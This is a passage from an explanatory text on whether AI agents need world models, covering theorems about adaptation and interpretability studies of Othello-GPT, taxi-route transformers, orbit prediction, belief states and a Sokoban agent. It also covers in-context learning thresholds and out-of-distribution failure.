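Richens and colleagues, who proved the theorem about agents with many goals, compare it with this earlier theorem and conclude that adapting to new environments requires strictly more knowledge than pursuing new goals. Their argument uses an environment whose state consists of two variables, $X$ and $Y$, where $X$ influences $Y$ within the same time step. An agent can plan for any goal if it knows how likely each combination of $X$ and $Y$ is after each action. Almost any such set of probabilities is equally compatible with $Y$ influencing $X$, so the agent doesn't need to know which variable influences the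 other.

Suppose a level has a warning light and a trap. At each step, both are on with probability 0.4, both are off with probability 0.4, and each is on alone with probability 0.1. The light might switch on the trap, or the trap might switch on the light, but which it is makes no difference to any plan as long as the level stays the same.

Now suppose someone disconnects the light so that it stays off. If the light controls the trap, the trap will be on 20% of the time, as it was before whenever the light was off. If the trap controls the light, the trap will still be on 50% of the time. An agent that would cross at a 20% risk but not at a 50% risk needs to know which one controls the other, even though someone has told it exactly what changed.

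The agent couldn't learn the causal direction by watching the original level for longer, because both directions produce the same observations. Richens and Everitt point out that training an agent to adapt can therefore involve a hidden causal discovery problem, which may be impossible to solve without further assumptions or data from changed environments. If the agent also trained on levels with a disconnected light, it could see how often the trap was on. This is a reason to vary the training environments instead of just collecting more data from one.

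An agent that adapts to new environments while pursuing a single utility needs "strictly more" knowledge only of the variables that affect that utility, not necessarily of the whole environment. It doesn't need to know about a flag in the level that has no effect on its score, but an agent that might be given any goal, including raising the flag, needs to know how the flag works.

Neither ability requires the agent to know what would have happened if it had acted differently on the same occasion. Nayebi shows that even exact transition probabilities don't generally settle such questions. For example, if two kinds of jump each succeed half the time, an agent that knows these rates still can't tell whether one would have succeeded on an attempt where the other failed.

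### Environments that nobody identifies for the agent

Yamin and colleagues consider an agent that isn't told which environment it is in and has to rely on its own experience. If two environments lead the agent to the same state but require different actions there, any policy that is close to optimal in both must usually reach that state with different memories in each environment.

Their bound uses the total variation distance (TV) between the memories that the agent could have on reaching the state in one environment and in the other, which is 1 if they never coincide:

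$$\text{TV} \ge 1 - \frac{\varepsilon}{\rho\,\gamma^{t_1} g} - \frac{\varepsilon}{\rho\,\gamma^{t_2} g}$$

where $\varepsilon$ is the most that the agent falls short of the best possible score in either environment, and $g$ is the minimum cost of a wrong action at the shared state. Good policies reach this state at times $t_1$ and $t_2$ with probability at least $\rho$, and $\gamma$ is the discount factor.

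Suppose every good policy reaches the same ledge at step 10, where the agent should jump in a high-jump level and take the long way round in a low-jump one. The wrong choice loses at least 20 points, the discount factor is 0.99, and the agent always scores within 2 points of the best possible. The distance is then at least 0.78. Someone who saw only the agent's memory at the ledge, and initially thought both kinds of level equally likely, could identify the level correctly at least 89% of the time.

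The memory might still record only "jump" or "go round", rather than the rules of the level. Yamin and colleagues prove that one can approximately recover the local transition probabilities from memory if it also contains enough information to estimate the values of a range of extra goals. However, they choose these goals so that their values are averages over the possible next states. An agent that can estimate all of those averages already has most of the information in the transition probabilities, so this assumption comes close to the conclusion and is much stronger than what the result about distinguishing environments assumes.

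The agent's score is again relative to the best policy for its actual environment. To satisfy the condition, it has to learn what kind of level it is in before it reaches the ledge and still score within 2 points of an agent that knew from the start. In some environments, no agent can do this.

### Choosing before there is any evidence

None of these papers draws the following conclusion, but it follows from the bound for agents with many goals. Take two environments that are identical except that a certain jump succeeds with probability 0.4 in one and 0.6 in the other. Suppose an agent has a failure rate of at most $\delta = 0.1$ on all goals up to depth $n = 201$, in both environments. An observer who uses the method of Richens and colleagues can then estimate the success probability with an error of at most

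$$\sqrt{\frac{2 \times 0.4 \times 0.6}{200 \times 0.9}} \approx 0.052$$

The bound is the same for 0.6, so the estimate must be between about 0.35 and 0.45 in one environment and between about 0.55 and 0.65 in the other. An agent that hasn't observed anything that distinguishes the environments can't satisfy both conditions.

This step depends on how the original proof gets its estimate. The observer uses only the agent's first action, $\pi(a_0 \mid s_0; \psi)$, in each bet on how often the jump will succeed in 100 attempts. The agent chooses this action knowing only the starting state $s_0$ and the goal $\psi$, which are the same in both environments. It therefore makes the same choices in both, and the observer gets the same estimate.

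Choosing the first action at random doesn't help. Suppose the agent must bet on whether there will be more than 50 successes. The correct bet wins about 98% of the time when the success probability is 0.4 and 97% of the time when it is 0.6. An agent that picks its bet by tossing a coin wins half the time in each environment, so its failure rate relative to the correct bet is about 0.49. Favouring either bet would raise the failure rate in one of the environments.

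Seeing evidence before the bet changes this, as with the test jump at the ledge. An agent that has watched about 40 attempts can reduce its failure rate to about 0.1 in both environments, while a prior-only policy would do no better than before. If competence is measured against the actual environment, a prior-only policy therefore can't achieve it here, and an adaptive agent can do so only if it gets the evidence before deciding.

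Competence can instead be measured against the best expected performance under the prior. If the two environments are equally likely and the agent has seen nothing, its best option is to bet that there will be at most 50 successes, which wins about 50.5% of the time. A policy that relies only on the prior can make that bet, so it has zero regret by this standard, even though it almost always loses in one of the environments.

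That holds only while there is no evidence. After the 40 attempts, a policy that ignored them would have large regret by this standard too. Nayebi's lower bound concerns this kind of failure. Each bet is compared with the best one given the agent's history, so the agent is penalised for forgetting evidence that would have reversed its bet, but not for not knowing what it had no chance to learn.

Richens and colleagues expect that when an agent can't learn an accurate model in advance, it will need to do some learning during operation, and that how quickly it can interact with its environment will limit how fast it learns.

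### What form the memory takes

These theorems specify what information an agent needs, but not how the agent stores and uses it. Wentworth's theorem comes closest to requiring an internal model, because all the data from the first round has to pass through a limited memory. But Wentworth's setup assumes that the memory is a separate component, and the theorem doesn't prove that every good agent must have one. The theorem also allows any encoding that preserves the posterior.

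The player choosing between a payment and a ticket could label the ten possible values of the net evidence with ten arbitrary symbols. It would need a rule for changing the symbol after each result, and a 90-entry table giving the best choice for each symbol and each of the nine payments. Its final memory would then make exactly the distinctions Wentworth's theorem requires, and the player would choose optimally without calculating a probability.

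Nayebi's results also don't require memory to take a particular form. They apply to any memory that is a function of the agent's history, including a complete recording of it. Nayebi proves that if two agents have vanishing regret on the same tests, and neither remembers more than it needs, each agent's memory can be translated into the other's. The two memories then carry the same information, but one could be an orderly list of probabilities and the other a set of arbitrary labels.

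An explicit model is one way to meet the requirements. *Planning under Distribution Shifts with Causal POMDPs* (2026) describes a planner for environments that may have changed in unknown ways. The planner keeps a joint belief over the current state and the possible changes, and updates both as it observes more. For a fixed number of steps, the expected value of each plan is a linear function of this belief, so existing methods for planning with hidden states still work. A separate model is therefore sufficient for such planning, but no theorem here shows that it is necessary, or that an agent with the required information must use that information to compare plans.

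## What trained networks contain

Researchers can look inside a trained neural network to find out what information it stores and how it uses that information. Each layer turns its input into a list of numbers called activations. Researchers can read these numbers, or change them and see how the network's behavior changes.

### Three kinds of evidence

A probe is a small, separate model trained to predict some fact about the world from a network's activations. If a probe can predict the jump height while a network plays a platform level, the activations carry information about the jump height. But that information may already be in the input, and the network may not use it. Mikulik and colleagues could often recover counts of past results even from untrained networks.

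A raw probe score is therefore hard to interpret. Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, proposes comparing it with a floor, which is how well simple features of the input already predict the fact, and a ceiling, which is how well the whole input could predict it. With each measured by $R^2$, the share of variation that a prediction explains, the probe's share of the available headroom is

$$U = \frac{R^2_{\text{probe}} - R^2_{\text{floor}}}{R^2_{\text{ceiling}} - R^2_{\text{floor}}}$$

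Garg tested this on transformers that estimate an effect from several studies. The network sees each study's result and sampling error, but has to infer how much the true effect varies between studies. On data with relatively more sampling error, the $R^2$ of a probe for the studies' combined precision fell from 0.64 to 0.40. The drop came from less informative data rather than a worse representation. The ceiling fell from 0.82 to 0.47 and the floor rose from 0.01 to 0.09, so the probe's share of the range between them rose slightly, from 78% to 82%.

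To test whether a network uses a fact, researchers edit its activations so that the probe reads a different fact, then check whether the network's output changes to match. A successful edit shows that the output depends on that part of the activations, but not how the network computed the fact. A large edit can also disrupt the network in ways unrelated to the fact, so researchers compare it with random edits of similar size.

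Behavioural tests check whether a network's answers are consistent with one another. For example, a network that gives driving directions should allow the same turns after two different routes to the same street corner. Like the methods for extracting transition probabilities from an agent's choices, these tests don't require access to the network's activations. However, they can't distinguish a network with an inaccurate map from one that has an accurate map but has lost track of its position.

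### The board in Othello-GPT

In Othello, two players take turns placing discs on an eight-by-eight board. Each move must trap a line of the opponent's discs between the new disc and another of the player's own, and the trapped discs then change colour. For *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained an eight-layer transformer, Othello-GPT, on 20 million games of random legal moves. Its training data contained only lists of squares, such as "D3, C5", with no rules or pictures of the board, and it learned to predict the next square.

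The network's top prediction was illegal only 0.01% of the time. To check that it hadn't memorised games, Li and colleagues picked one of the four possible opening moves and trained another copy without any games that began with it. This removed a quarter of all possible games, but the error rate rose only to 0.02%.

They then trained probes to identify each square as black, white or empty. Linear probes, which take weighted sums of the activations, were wrong about at least 20% of squares, not much better than on an untrained network. Nonlinear probes were wrong about only 1.7% at the best layer, compared with over 25% on an untrained network. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) cautions that a nonlinear probe might itself compute the board. The poor result on the untrained network is some evidence against this, though the trained network might supply the same information in a form the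 probe can use more easily.

Later work largely removed this doubt. *Tensor Product Representation Probes Reveal Shared Structure Across Linear Directions* (2026) recounts that linear probes can read the board if they label discs as the current player's or the opponent's instead of as black or white. The earlier linear probes had failed because they used the wrong labels, so a failed probe is weak evidence that a network lacks the information.

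Li and colleagues also edited the activations so that their probe read a different colour on one square. If the network used the board encoded in those activations, its predictions should then have matched the legal moves in the edited position. Measured against those moves, its predictions averaged 2.68 errors before the edit and 0.12 after. On 1,000 positions that no legal game could reach, the average fell from 2.59 to 0.06. The network can't have stored responses to these positions, since they never occurred in training.

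A 2024 study of the same kind of network found that it computes the state of the board using many local rules. One neuron roughly follows this rule: if someone has just played A4, and B4 and C4 are occupied, mark B4, C4 and D4 as the opponent's. The rule doesn't apply to the same pattern elsewhere on the board. It also misfires if B4 or C4 already belonged to the player who moved, and later layers have to correct the error.

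Other neurons detect patterns that make a move legal. Othello has 1,036 such patterns, and neurons in three layers detected about 75% of them almost perfectly. The researchers thought the network most likely used a collection of independent heuristics, although they couldn't rule out that it had also learned a more compact algorithm.

Both descriptions can be true. The probes and edits show that the network represents the board and uses it to predict moves, while the neurons show how it computes the board's state. A person who kept track of a game by memorising hundreds of special cases would still know where the discs were.

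The architecture also favours local rules. A person updates the board after each of up to 60 moves, but the network has only eight layers. Working out the board after one move uses too many of them for the result to serve as the starting point for the next. The network therefore has to process many moves in parallel, using rules that are usually right. Even an ordinary program that finds legal moves performs a long series of local checks.

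Ruthenis's heuristics connect a situation directly to an action, but many of Othello-GPT's connect a list of moves to a fact about the board. The network uses these stored heuristics to build a model of the situation, which complicates the contrast between heuristics and models.

### A map of Manhattan

In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained transformers on directions for taxi rides in Manhattan. Each set of directions had a starting point, a destination and a series of turns, such as "north, east, east". The street map had 4,580 intersections and 9,846 streets. One network trained on the shortest routes, another on the shortest routes after random changes to the street lengths, and a third on random walks.

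Almost every turn the networks predicted was legal, and 97% of the first network's routes were the shortest possible. However, predicting legal moves is a weak test of a world model. Vafa and colleagues illustrate this with a version of Connect 4 that continues until the board is full. If each column has room for 1,000 discs, a program that picks columns at random, regardless of the board's state, makes a legal move in more than 99% of positions.

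They therefore compared routes that reached the same intersection with the same destination. A network with a coherent map should allow the same continuations after both. On a scale where a perfect map scores 1, the shortest-route network scored 0.10, the second network 0.05 and the random-walk network 0.50. They also forced the networks to take detours by sometimes replacing the predicted turn with a random legal one. The table gives the share of rides in which the network made no illegal turn:

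| Training routes | No detours | 1% of turns replaced | 10% | 50% | 75% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest | 99% | 69% | 8% | 0% | 0% |
| Shortest, with altered street lengths | 96% | 52% | 3% | 0% | 0% |
| Random walks | 99% | 99% | 100% | 97% | 74% |

When Vafa and colleagues drew the map implied by the random-walk network's routes, it contained streets that ran in impossible directions and passed over other streets. They concluded that even this network was far from recovering the real map.

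That conclusion hasn't held up for the random-walk network. In *World Modeling in Transformers*, Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026) found an accurate map inside it. For 99.6% of intersections, they could tell from the activations at least 90% of the time that the taxi was there. Probes for the effect of each turn identified the correct next intersection for 89% of legal moves.

The network also used this map. When a taxi was one turn from its destination, Beckmann and colleagues edited the activations to place it at a different intersection, where a different turn led to the same destination. The network chose the right turn for the new position in 93% of 200 cases, compared with 8% with random edits and none without an edit. The researchers also found a "compass" that represents the direction of the destination. Without it, the network still made legal turns but rarely reached distant destinations.

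The network made mistakes largely because it lost track of its location. It represents thousands of intersections as overlapping patterns of activity, so when the signal for the true position weakens, another intersection's pattern can replace it. This tends to happen on long rides that are still far from their destination. Such cases made up 0.1% of positions in training but 5.4% in the test.

Beckmann and colleagues re-examined 146 pairs of routes from the consistency test. In every pair, including the 94 that failed the test, the activations placed both taxis at the correct shared intersection. The failures came later, as the continuations led to unfamiliar kinds of ride.

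The researchers then strengthened the signal for the correct intersection after every move. This raised the share of ordinary rides without an illegal turn from 91.5% to 97.3%, eliminating about two-thirds of the failures. When they replaced 75% of turns with the network's least likely legal turn, strengthening the signal raised the share of successful rides only from 63% to 72%. A weak position signal therefore explains some of the failures on detours, but most of them remained.

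Many of the network's mistakes about its position are harmless, because intersections with the same legal turns have similar patterns of activity, and a network that confuses two of them may still choose a legal turn. The network has learned a measure of similarity based on which actions are possible, much like the one Ruthenis's model of stored responses needs.

The original conclusion still seems right for the networks trained on shortest routes. Only 12.7% of intersections met the 90% standard in the first network and 17.1% in the second. Both networks could track direction but showed little sign of representing how the streets connect. Tracking direction was enough to find routes like those in training, which always follow an efficient path to the destination. Random walks pass through the same intersections in many different ways, so training on them more strongly favors learning the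 street connections.

### Accurate orbits without a law of gravity

Vafa, Chang and colleagues asked in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025) whether a network that predicts orbits has learned the physics behind them. They trained a transformer on 10 million simulated sequences of planets orbiting a sun. The transformer predicted the planets' next positions with an $R^2$ above 0.9999 in solar systems it hadn't seen.

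Vafa and colleagues then trained the network further to predict the gravitational force on each planet. Under Newton's law, this force is proportional to $m_1m_2/r^2$, where $m_1$ and $m_2$ are the two masses and $r$ is the distance between them. The network's predictions were poor. When the researchers searched for a formula that described the predictions, they got a different one for each of five samples of solar systems. One was $\cos(\cos(2.19\,m_1))$, which doesn't depend on distance. A comparison model that received the true masses, positions and velocities recovered Newton's law every time.

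A network can predict an orbit without knowing about forces. Johannes Kepler described planetary orbits as ellipses decades before Newton explained them. A network that sees enough of a planet's past path could similarly fit a curve to that path and extend it. *From Kepler to Newton* (2026) supports this explanation. It reports that transformers with a long record of past positions learn a geometric model like Kepler's, while those with a short record learn one based on forces. Making the network treat nearby positions as similar also helps. The failure to learn forces therefore came from design and training choices, not from a general inability of transformers to learn physics.

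A network that fits curves has an accurate situational model of one orbit but no general law of gravity. It can do its original task very well and still have learned little that helps with questions about forces. The experiment is weaker evidence about what the activations contain, because further training tests how readily a network reuses information, and a network could contain information it fails to reuse.

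Vafa and colleagues applied the same idea to Othello. They invented many small tasks in which the correct answer depended only on the board, trained networks on each, and checked whether games that reached the same board got the same answer. A transformer already trained on Othello scored 0.70 out of 1, and an untrained one scored 0.71. When they trained networks to output the board itself, the predicted boards were often wrong but had the same legal moves as the true ones. The networks had recovered enough of the board to predict the next move.

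This is compatible with the earlier probe results. An error rate of 1.7% per square still means about one wrong square per board. Some errors make no difference to the next move, and the network can recompute the board from the full list of moves at the next step. It learned a situational model suited to one task, which doesn't necessarily help with others.

### Belief states in a transformer

The board, the taxi's position and the orbit can all be worked out from what the network has seen, so none requires a probability distribution. *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream* (Shai, Marzen and colleagues, 2024) studies a process whose state stays uncertain. The process has three hidden states, each with its own letter (A, B or C), and produces one letter per step. At each step, it stays in its current state with probability 0.9 and moves to each of the others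 with probability 0.05. It then produces the resulting state's letter with probability 0.85 and each of the other letters with probability 0.075.

An observer who knows these probabilities can update a belief about the hidden state after each letter. If $b$ lists the probabilities of the three states and $T^{(x)}$ gives the chance of each transition together with the letter $x$, the new belief is

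$$b' = \frac{b\,T^{(x)}}{b\,T^{(x)}\mathbf{1}}$$

where multiplying by $\mathbf{1}$, a column of ones, adds up the numerator's entries so that the new probabilities sum to one. Starting from equal probabilities, the first few beliefs are:

| Letters seen | State A | State B | State C |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 33.3% | 33.3% | 33.3% |
| A | 85.0% | 7.5% | 7.5% |
| A, A | 97.5% | 1.3% | 1.3% |
| A, B | 35.5% | 59.3% | 5.2% |
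| B, A | 59.3% | 35.5% | 5.2% |

The order of the evidence matters here, unlike in the switch game, because the hidden state can change between letters. Each belief is a point in a triangle, where each corner represents certainty about a different state. A new letter moves every possible belief into a smaller, distorted copy of the triangle. Repeating this for every string of letters produces a fractal, a shape with similar detail at every scale.

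Shai and colleagues trained a small transformer to predict the next letter and looked for this shape in its activations. They used linear regression to turn the 64 numbers in the final layer into three probabilities. The result closely resembled the predicted fractal, with a mean squared error of about 0.0004, which is a typical distance of about 0.02 from the correct belief. The fit was about as good when they used 20% of the data to find the linear map and tested it on the rest. When they shuffled the beliefs among the letter strings, all the points collapsed to the centre, so the pattern wasn't produced by the regression itself.

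The transformer's activations moved to the point that Bayes' rule gives for the preceding letters, which is evidence of an updated prior. With a fixed prior, the network's belief would have stayed at the centre of the triangle after every string, and it would always have given the three letters equal probability. The process's probabilities were the same in every string, so the network could store them in its weights as a generic model, while its activations represented the state of the current string.

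In this process, different beliefs also imply different predictions for the next letter, so the network might have represented only those predictions. Shai and colleagues therefore tried a process that produces two random binary digits and then a third that is 1 only if the first two differ. The second digit is equally likely to be 0 or 1 whatever the first was, but an observer has to remember the first to predict the third. The distances between the network's representations matched the distances between beliefs much better ($R^2$ of 0.95) than the distances between next-digit predictions (0.31). This time the beliefs were spread across several layers rather than fully contained in any one.

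Shai and colleagues didn't edit the activations, and they note that they didn't test how the network carries out the updates. Behavioural evidence partly fills this gap. In *The Bayesian Geometry of Transformer Attention*, Agarwal (2025) found that small transformers matched exact Bayesian posteriors to within about a thousandth of a bit, including on tasks where they had to eliminate hypotheses. Mikulik and colleagues had earlier found a match with Bayes-optimal behaviour in recurrent networks.

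*Beliefs in feedback* (2026) later found belief states in a more complicated setting, in transformers that predict the exchanges between two interacting agents. Linear probes could recover both agents' belief states from the final layer. The paper also proves that if the two beliefs start out independent, they can remain separate as evidence comes in. For two agents with ten hidden states each, a network can then store 20 probabilities instead of 100.

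Some networks keep less than a full posterior. In *Small transformers track Bayesian evidence for latent common causes* (2026), the activations encoded whether the evidence favoured a hidden cause, but not how much evidence there was. Similarly, a player with one press left in the switch game needs only the sign of the count. Such a memory still holds information about the situation, even though the exact posterior can't be recovered from it.

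### Plans in a Sokoban agent

A situational model can also include the agent's own future. In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) studied a model-free agent that played Sokoban on an eight-by-eight grid with four boxes. Its recurrent network had a grid-shaped memory and processed each observation three times before the agent acted.

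Bush and colleagues trained linear probes to predict two concepts for each square of the board. The first is the direction from which the agent will next step onto the square, if it ever does. The second is the direction in which the agent will next push a box off it. Both depend on what the agent will do, so neither is visible on the board. Probes given the agent's memory predicted them far better than probes given the board.

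Together, the predictions formed connected paths from boxes to targets. The paths grew forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets, and some changed when the first route turned out to be blocked. When the researchers made the agent wait five steps before moving, the paths predicted its later behaviour more accurately.

To test whether the agent follows these plans, Bush and colleagues designed levels with a short route and a long one. They edited the memory to mark the short route as unused and to point the agent towards the long one. Edits to the last of the network's three layers made the agent walk the long way in 98.8% of cases, compared with 27.8% for random edits. Similar edits made it push a box the long way in 80.6% of cases, compared with 4.1% for random edits. The effect on boxes was weaker in the first layer, at 56.2% compared with 31.5%.

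This goes further than the experiments with Dreamer, whose designers wrote the algorithm for practising in imagination, because here training on reward alone produced something like a search through possible plans. *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (2025) has since traced much of the mechanism the same type of agent uses to build plans. The evidence that the agent evaluates plans is less direct, because it consists mainly of examples in which a plan improves. The architecture also suits the puzzle unusually well, since each part of the memory corresponds to a square on the board. Bush and colleagues leave open whether an agent with a general-purpose design would learn to plan in an arbitrary environment.

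### Heuristics, generic models and situational models

These networks don't fall neatly into three groups, because most combine the different kinds of content:

| Network | Stored heuristics | Generic model | Situational model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Othello-GPT | Many rules for particular squares | The game's rules, spread over the heuristics | The current board, at least as far as legal moves require |
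| Taxi, shortest routes | Probably most of its skill | Little sign of a street map | The direction of the destination |
| Taxi, random walks | Not the main explanation | An accurate street map | The taxi's position, sometimes wrong |
| Orbits | Inconsistent rules for force | No sign of Newton's law | Probably the shape of the present orbit |
| Three-state process | No sign of them | The process's probabilities, implied by the updates | A belief about the hidden state |
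| Sokoban | Possible alongside planning | The effects of moves and pushes, implied by the plans | A plan for the present level |

The evidence is strongest for situational models, and in three cases (Othello, the random-walk taxi and Sokoban) researchers changed the network's behaviour by editing its model. But in most of these experiments the rules never varied. Manhattan's streets, for example, were the same on every ride, so the network only had to work out where the taxi was. These experiments show that a network can track the state, $s_t$, but not that it can identify which environment, $e$, it is in.

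Garg's experiment comes closer, because the amount of variation between studies differed across examples and the network couldn't know it in advance. A probe for this hidden quantity reached an $R^2$ of 0.64, out of a maximum of 0.76 that the data could support. Garg didn't test whether the network used what the probe found. *MetaOthello* (2026) brings the same kind of uncertainty to Othello by varying the rules. The same list of moves can then lead to different boards, so a network also needs evidence about which rules apply to determine the board.

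## When the environment lies outside the training distribution

A new level can differ from the training levels in three ways. It can be a new draw from the same distribution, such as a level with a jump height of 3.2 tiles when the training levels ranged from two to four. It can combine familiar elements in a new way, such as high jumps and shooting buttons that both occurred in training but never in the same level. Or it can contain a rule that never appeared in training, such as gravity that reverses whenever the character touches a wall.

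A learned prior helps most when the level is a new draw from the training distribution. If the agent has learned that distribution correctly, a Bayes-optimal policy gets the best possible average score on such levels. When a level combines familiar features in a new way, the value of the prior depends on its form. Suppose 20% of training levels had a high jump and 20% had a shooting button. An agent that treats these features as independent gives the combination a probability of 4%, which it can raise as it sees evidence. If its prior is instead a list of the levels it has seen, the probability is zero and stays zero whatever the evidence.

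When gravity reverses, any agent whose prior leaves out that possibility has no hypothesis that fits what it sees. Its generic knowledge may still help, since spikes still kill and shots still break vases.

### Few training tasks or many

A network trained on too few tasks can fail on a new one, even if it comes from the same distribution. Raventós, Paul and colleagues (2023), in *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression*, trained transformers on small prediction problems. Each task has eight hidden weights, $w$. An example consists of eight random numbers, $x$, and a result, $y = w \cdot x$ plus noise with variance 0.25. The network reads up to 16 examples of one task and predicts each result before seeing it. The researchers drew $M$ sets of weights from a normal distribution, trained the network only on those, and then tested it on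 new sets from the same distribution.

They compared the network with two ideal predictors, which estimate the weights as

$$\hat{w}_{\text{mem}} = \sum_{i=1}^{M} p(w_i \mid \text{examples})\, w_i \qquad\qquad \hat{w}_{\text{ridge}} = (X^{\top}X + \sigma^2 I)^{-1} X^{\top} y$$

The memorising predictor, on the left, assumes that the task is one of the $M$ training tasks and averages them, weighted by their posterior probability. Ridge regression, on the right, has the full normal distribution as its prior, so it allows any weights. $X$ and $y$ hold the examples seen so far, and $\sigma^2$ is the noise variance.

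A case with one weight shows the difference. Suppose the length of a jump is $w$ tiles for each second the player holds the button, plus the same noise, and every training level had $w = 1$ or $w = 3$. In a new level $w$ is 2.2, and three one-second presses each carry the character 2.2 tiles. The memorising predictor then assigns 99% probability to $w = 3$ and predicts a jump of 2.98 tiles for another one-second press, while ridge regression predicts 2.03. With more presses, the memorising predictor's prediction would approach 3, and ridge regression's would approach the correct value of 2.2.

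With up to about 64 training tasks, the network matched the memorising predictor, doing very well on those tasks and badly on new ones. With more tasks it moved towards ridge regression. Raventós and colleagues place the threshold between 16,384 and 32,768 tasks. More examples of each task made the network more like the memorising predictor below this threshold and more like ridge regression above it, even though memorising would have given a lower training error. A smaller network had a lower threshold, between 2,048 and 4,096 tasks.

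They also tested tasks halfway between two training tasks. With 32 training tasks, the network did no better on these than the memorising predictor, and with 32,768 it did as well as ridge regression. With an intermediate number of training tasks, it also beat a memorising predictor that blurred the stored tasks together by the best possible amount, so blurring doesn't explain the improvement.

The threshold roughly doubled each time the number of weights doubled, from about $2^{14}$ tasks with 8 weights to $2^{15}$ with 16 and $2^{16}$ with 32, while the number of cases needed to cover the space grows exponentially with the number of weights. So a network can learn to handle a whole space of tasks from a tiny sample of it.

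Networks on both sides of the threshold adapt to the examples in their input, but they differ in which environments they can adapt to, much like the networks trained on 128 and 32,000 mazes discussed earlier. But every new task in the experiment still had results that depend linearly on $x$. A network that has learned ridge regression would fit a straight line to data from a curve, because its training included no curves.

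### Explanations of the threshold

It is surprising that a network would ever prefer the predictor with the higher training error. Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally*, explain it as a trade-off between error and complexity. In their model, the log odds that a network behaves like the memorising predictor after $N$ steps of training on $D$ tasks are

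$$\eta(N, D) = \gamma N^{1-\alpha}\, \Delta L(D) - \Delta K(D)^{\beta}$$

$\Delta L$ is the memorising predictor's advantage in training error. The last term penalises its extra complexity. Wurgaft and colleagues estimated complexity by compressing the code and data each predictor needs. The memorising predictor's list grows with each added task, while the formula for ridge regression stays the same length. With only the three constants $\alpha$, $\beta$ and $\gamma$ fitted to the networks' behaviour, the model predicted the regression networks' outputs with an average $R^2$ of 0.97.

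Early in training the penalty dominates and the network generalises. The error term grows with $N$, so the network may later switch to memorising. The time until this switch is proportional to $(\Delta K^{\beta}/\Delta L)^{1/(1-\alpha)}$. If $\alpha$ were 0.5, doubling the ratio of penalty to advantage would quadruple this time.

Gibson, Cui and Reddy (2026), in *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers*, found that the order in which a network develops its abilities also matters. Their networks predicted sequences of ten symbols generated by Markov chains. Each chain sets the chance of each symbol based only on the one before. A network can generalise by counting what has followed the current symbol earlier in the sequence, or it can memorise the training chains and identify which one produced the sequence.

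The circuits for these two methods compete during training. Whichever predicts better early on gains more influence over the output, and so gets trained more. The network ended up memorising when there were fewer than about 94 chains and counting when there were more. This threshold roughly doubled when the researchers slowed the development of the counting circuit, and rose tenfold when they sped up memorisation by giving the network each chain's identity.

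When trained on between 94 and about 7,000 chains, the network first generalises and then, with enough further training, memorises. Gibson and colleagues estimate that above about 7,000 chains it never memorises, probably because it can't store so many. They extrapolated this upper threshold from how quickly the switch to memorising slows down as chains are added, so it is less certain than the threshold of 94.

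Raventós and colleagues found that, above their threshold, longer training only brings a network closer to ridge regression. Wurgaft and colleagues saw networks with many training tasks drift slowly towards memorising, though in a simpler problem where the network had to infer the mix of balls in an urn. Both findings could be right if some networks were below the second threshold and others above it. Training an agent too long on old environments can make it lose its ability to handle new ones.

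*Solvable dynamical model of in-context learning* (2026) finds a similar split in a model simple enough to analyse mathematically. The error on new tasks rises during training if there are few training tasks and falls steadily if there are many. *Pretrain-Test Task Alignment Governs Generalization in In-Context Learning* (2025) reports that the transition also occurs when the training tasks favour some directions over others, and that it doesn't depend on which tasks are in the test.

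Gibson and colleagues also provide evidence that their network represented which environment it was in, as distinct from the current state, and used that representation to make its predictions. The Othello and Manhattan experiments, where the rules never varied, lacked this evidence. The network had memorised 64 chains. When the researchers replaced its internal summary of one sequence with its summary of a sequence from another chain, it predicted by the second chain's rules.

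### How different the training tasks are

A large number of training tasks may still come from a narrow range. *When can in-context learning generalize out of task distribution?* (2025) separates the number of tasks from their range by treating each task as a direction in space. The training tasks all lie within some angle of a central direction. The experiment used angles from 15° to 180° and between 4 and 2,048 tasks, for a total of 480 networks.

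Networks trained on few tasks failed on new tasks both inside and outside the training region. Networks trained on many tasks from a narrow region handled new tasks from that region but not from outside it. Once the region extended more than about 120° from its centre, they also handled tasks 175° from the centre, almost the opposite direction. In three dimensions, a region that size covers three quarters of all directions, so the networks needed broad coverage before they could extrapolate to the rest. Changing the number of dimensions or the depth of the network left the transition at about the same angle.

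### Where adaptation breaks

An agent that infers its environment and then acts on the result can fail at either step. Zintgraf and colleagues expect variBAD to fail at both when the test environments come from a different distribution than the training environments. They write that "the inference procedure will be wrong" and that the policy "will not be able to interpret a changed posterior".

Suppose an agent has trained on jumps of two to four tiles and then meets a jump of seven. Its encoder may estimate four with high confidence, just as the memorising predictor settled on 3 when the answer was 2.2. If the encoder does output seven, the policy has never received that value, and its training does not determine where the agent will take off. Zintgraf and colleagues suggest training the encoder and decoder further, and either updating the policy or planning explicitly. A planner could use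 a correct estimate of seven without having trained on it.

The agent also has to notice that something is wrong, and its posterior may not show this. In the noisy switch game, suppose both switches are broken and the player alternates between them, pressing each five times. Each failure on the left counts against environment A, and each failure on the right counts equally against B, so the player ends with the 60% it started with. But ten failures in a row would happen only about once in 9,500 games if either hypothesis were true. The posterior only compares the hypotheses with one another, so the agent needs a separate check on whether any of them predicts the results well. Zintgraf and colleagues propose that variBAD's decoder, which is not used after training, could provide one.

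### Rules learned in one place

A learned model can fail even when the environment's rules stay the same. Mesbah and Wu (2026), in *Before We Adapt*, distinguish changes in an environment's rules, such as what an action does, from changes in its layout or location. They tested only changes in layout and location, where old knowledge should be easiest to reuse, and left changes in rules for later work.

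Their agents move around a grid of four rooms, each 13 cells across, by turning left, turning right or stepping forward. Mesbah and Wu used two kinds of agent that learn to predict the results of their actions, Dyna-Q and TD-MPC. They trained each for 100,000 steps in one room, froze it, and measured its predictions in the other rooms from every free cell, facing in every direction. They repeated this with six random seeds and three kinds of observation, and scored the change in error as

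$$G = \log_{10}\frac{\text{error in the new setting}}{\text{average error in the training room}}$$

A score of 1 means ten times the error. Agents that observed their coordinates and direction made much worse predictions in new rooms, especially in the room where both coordinates were outside the training range. Agents that observed their distance from the nearest obstacle on each side stayed much more accurate, and agents that observed both fell in between. Mesbah and Wu present the scores as colour maps, which show a consistent pattern more than exact figures.

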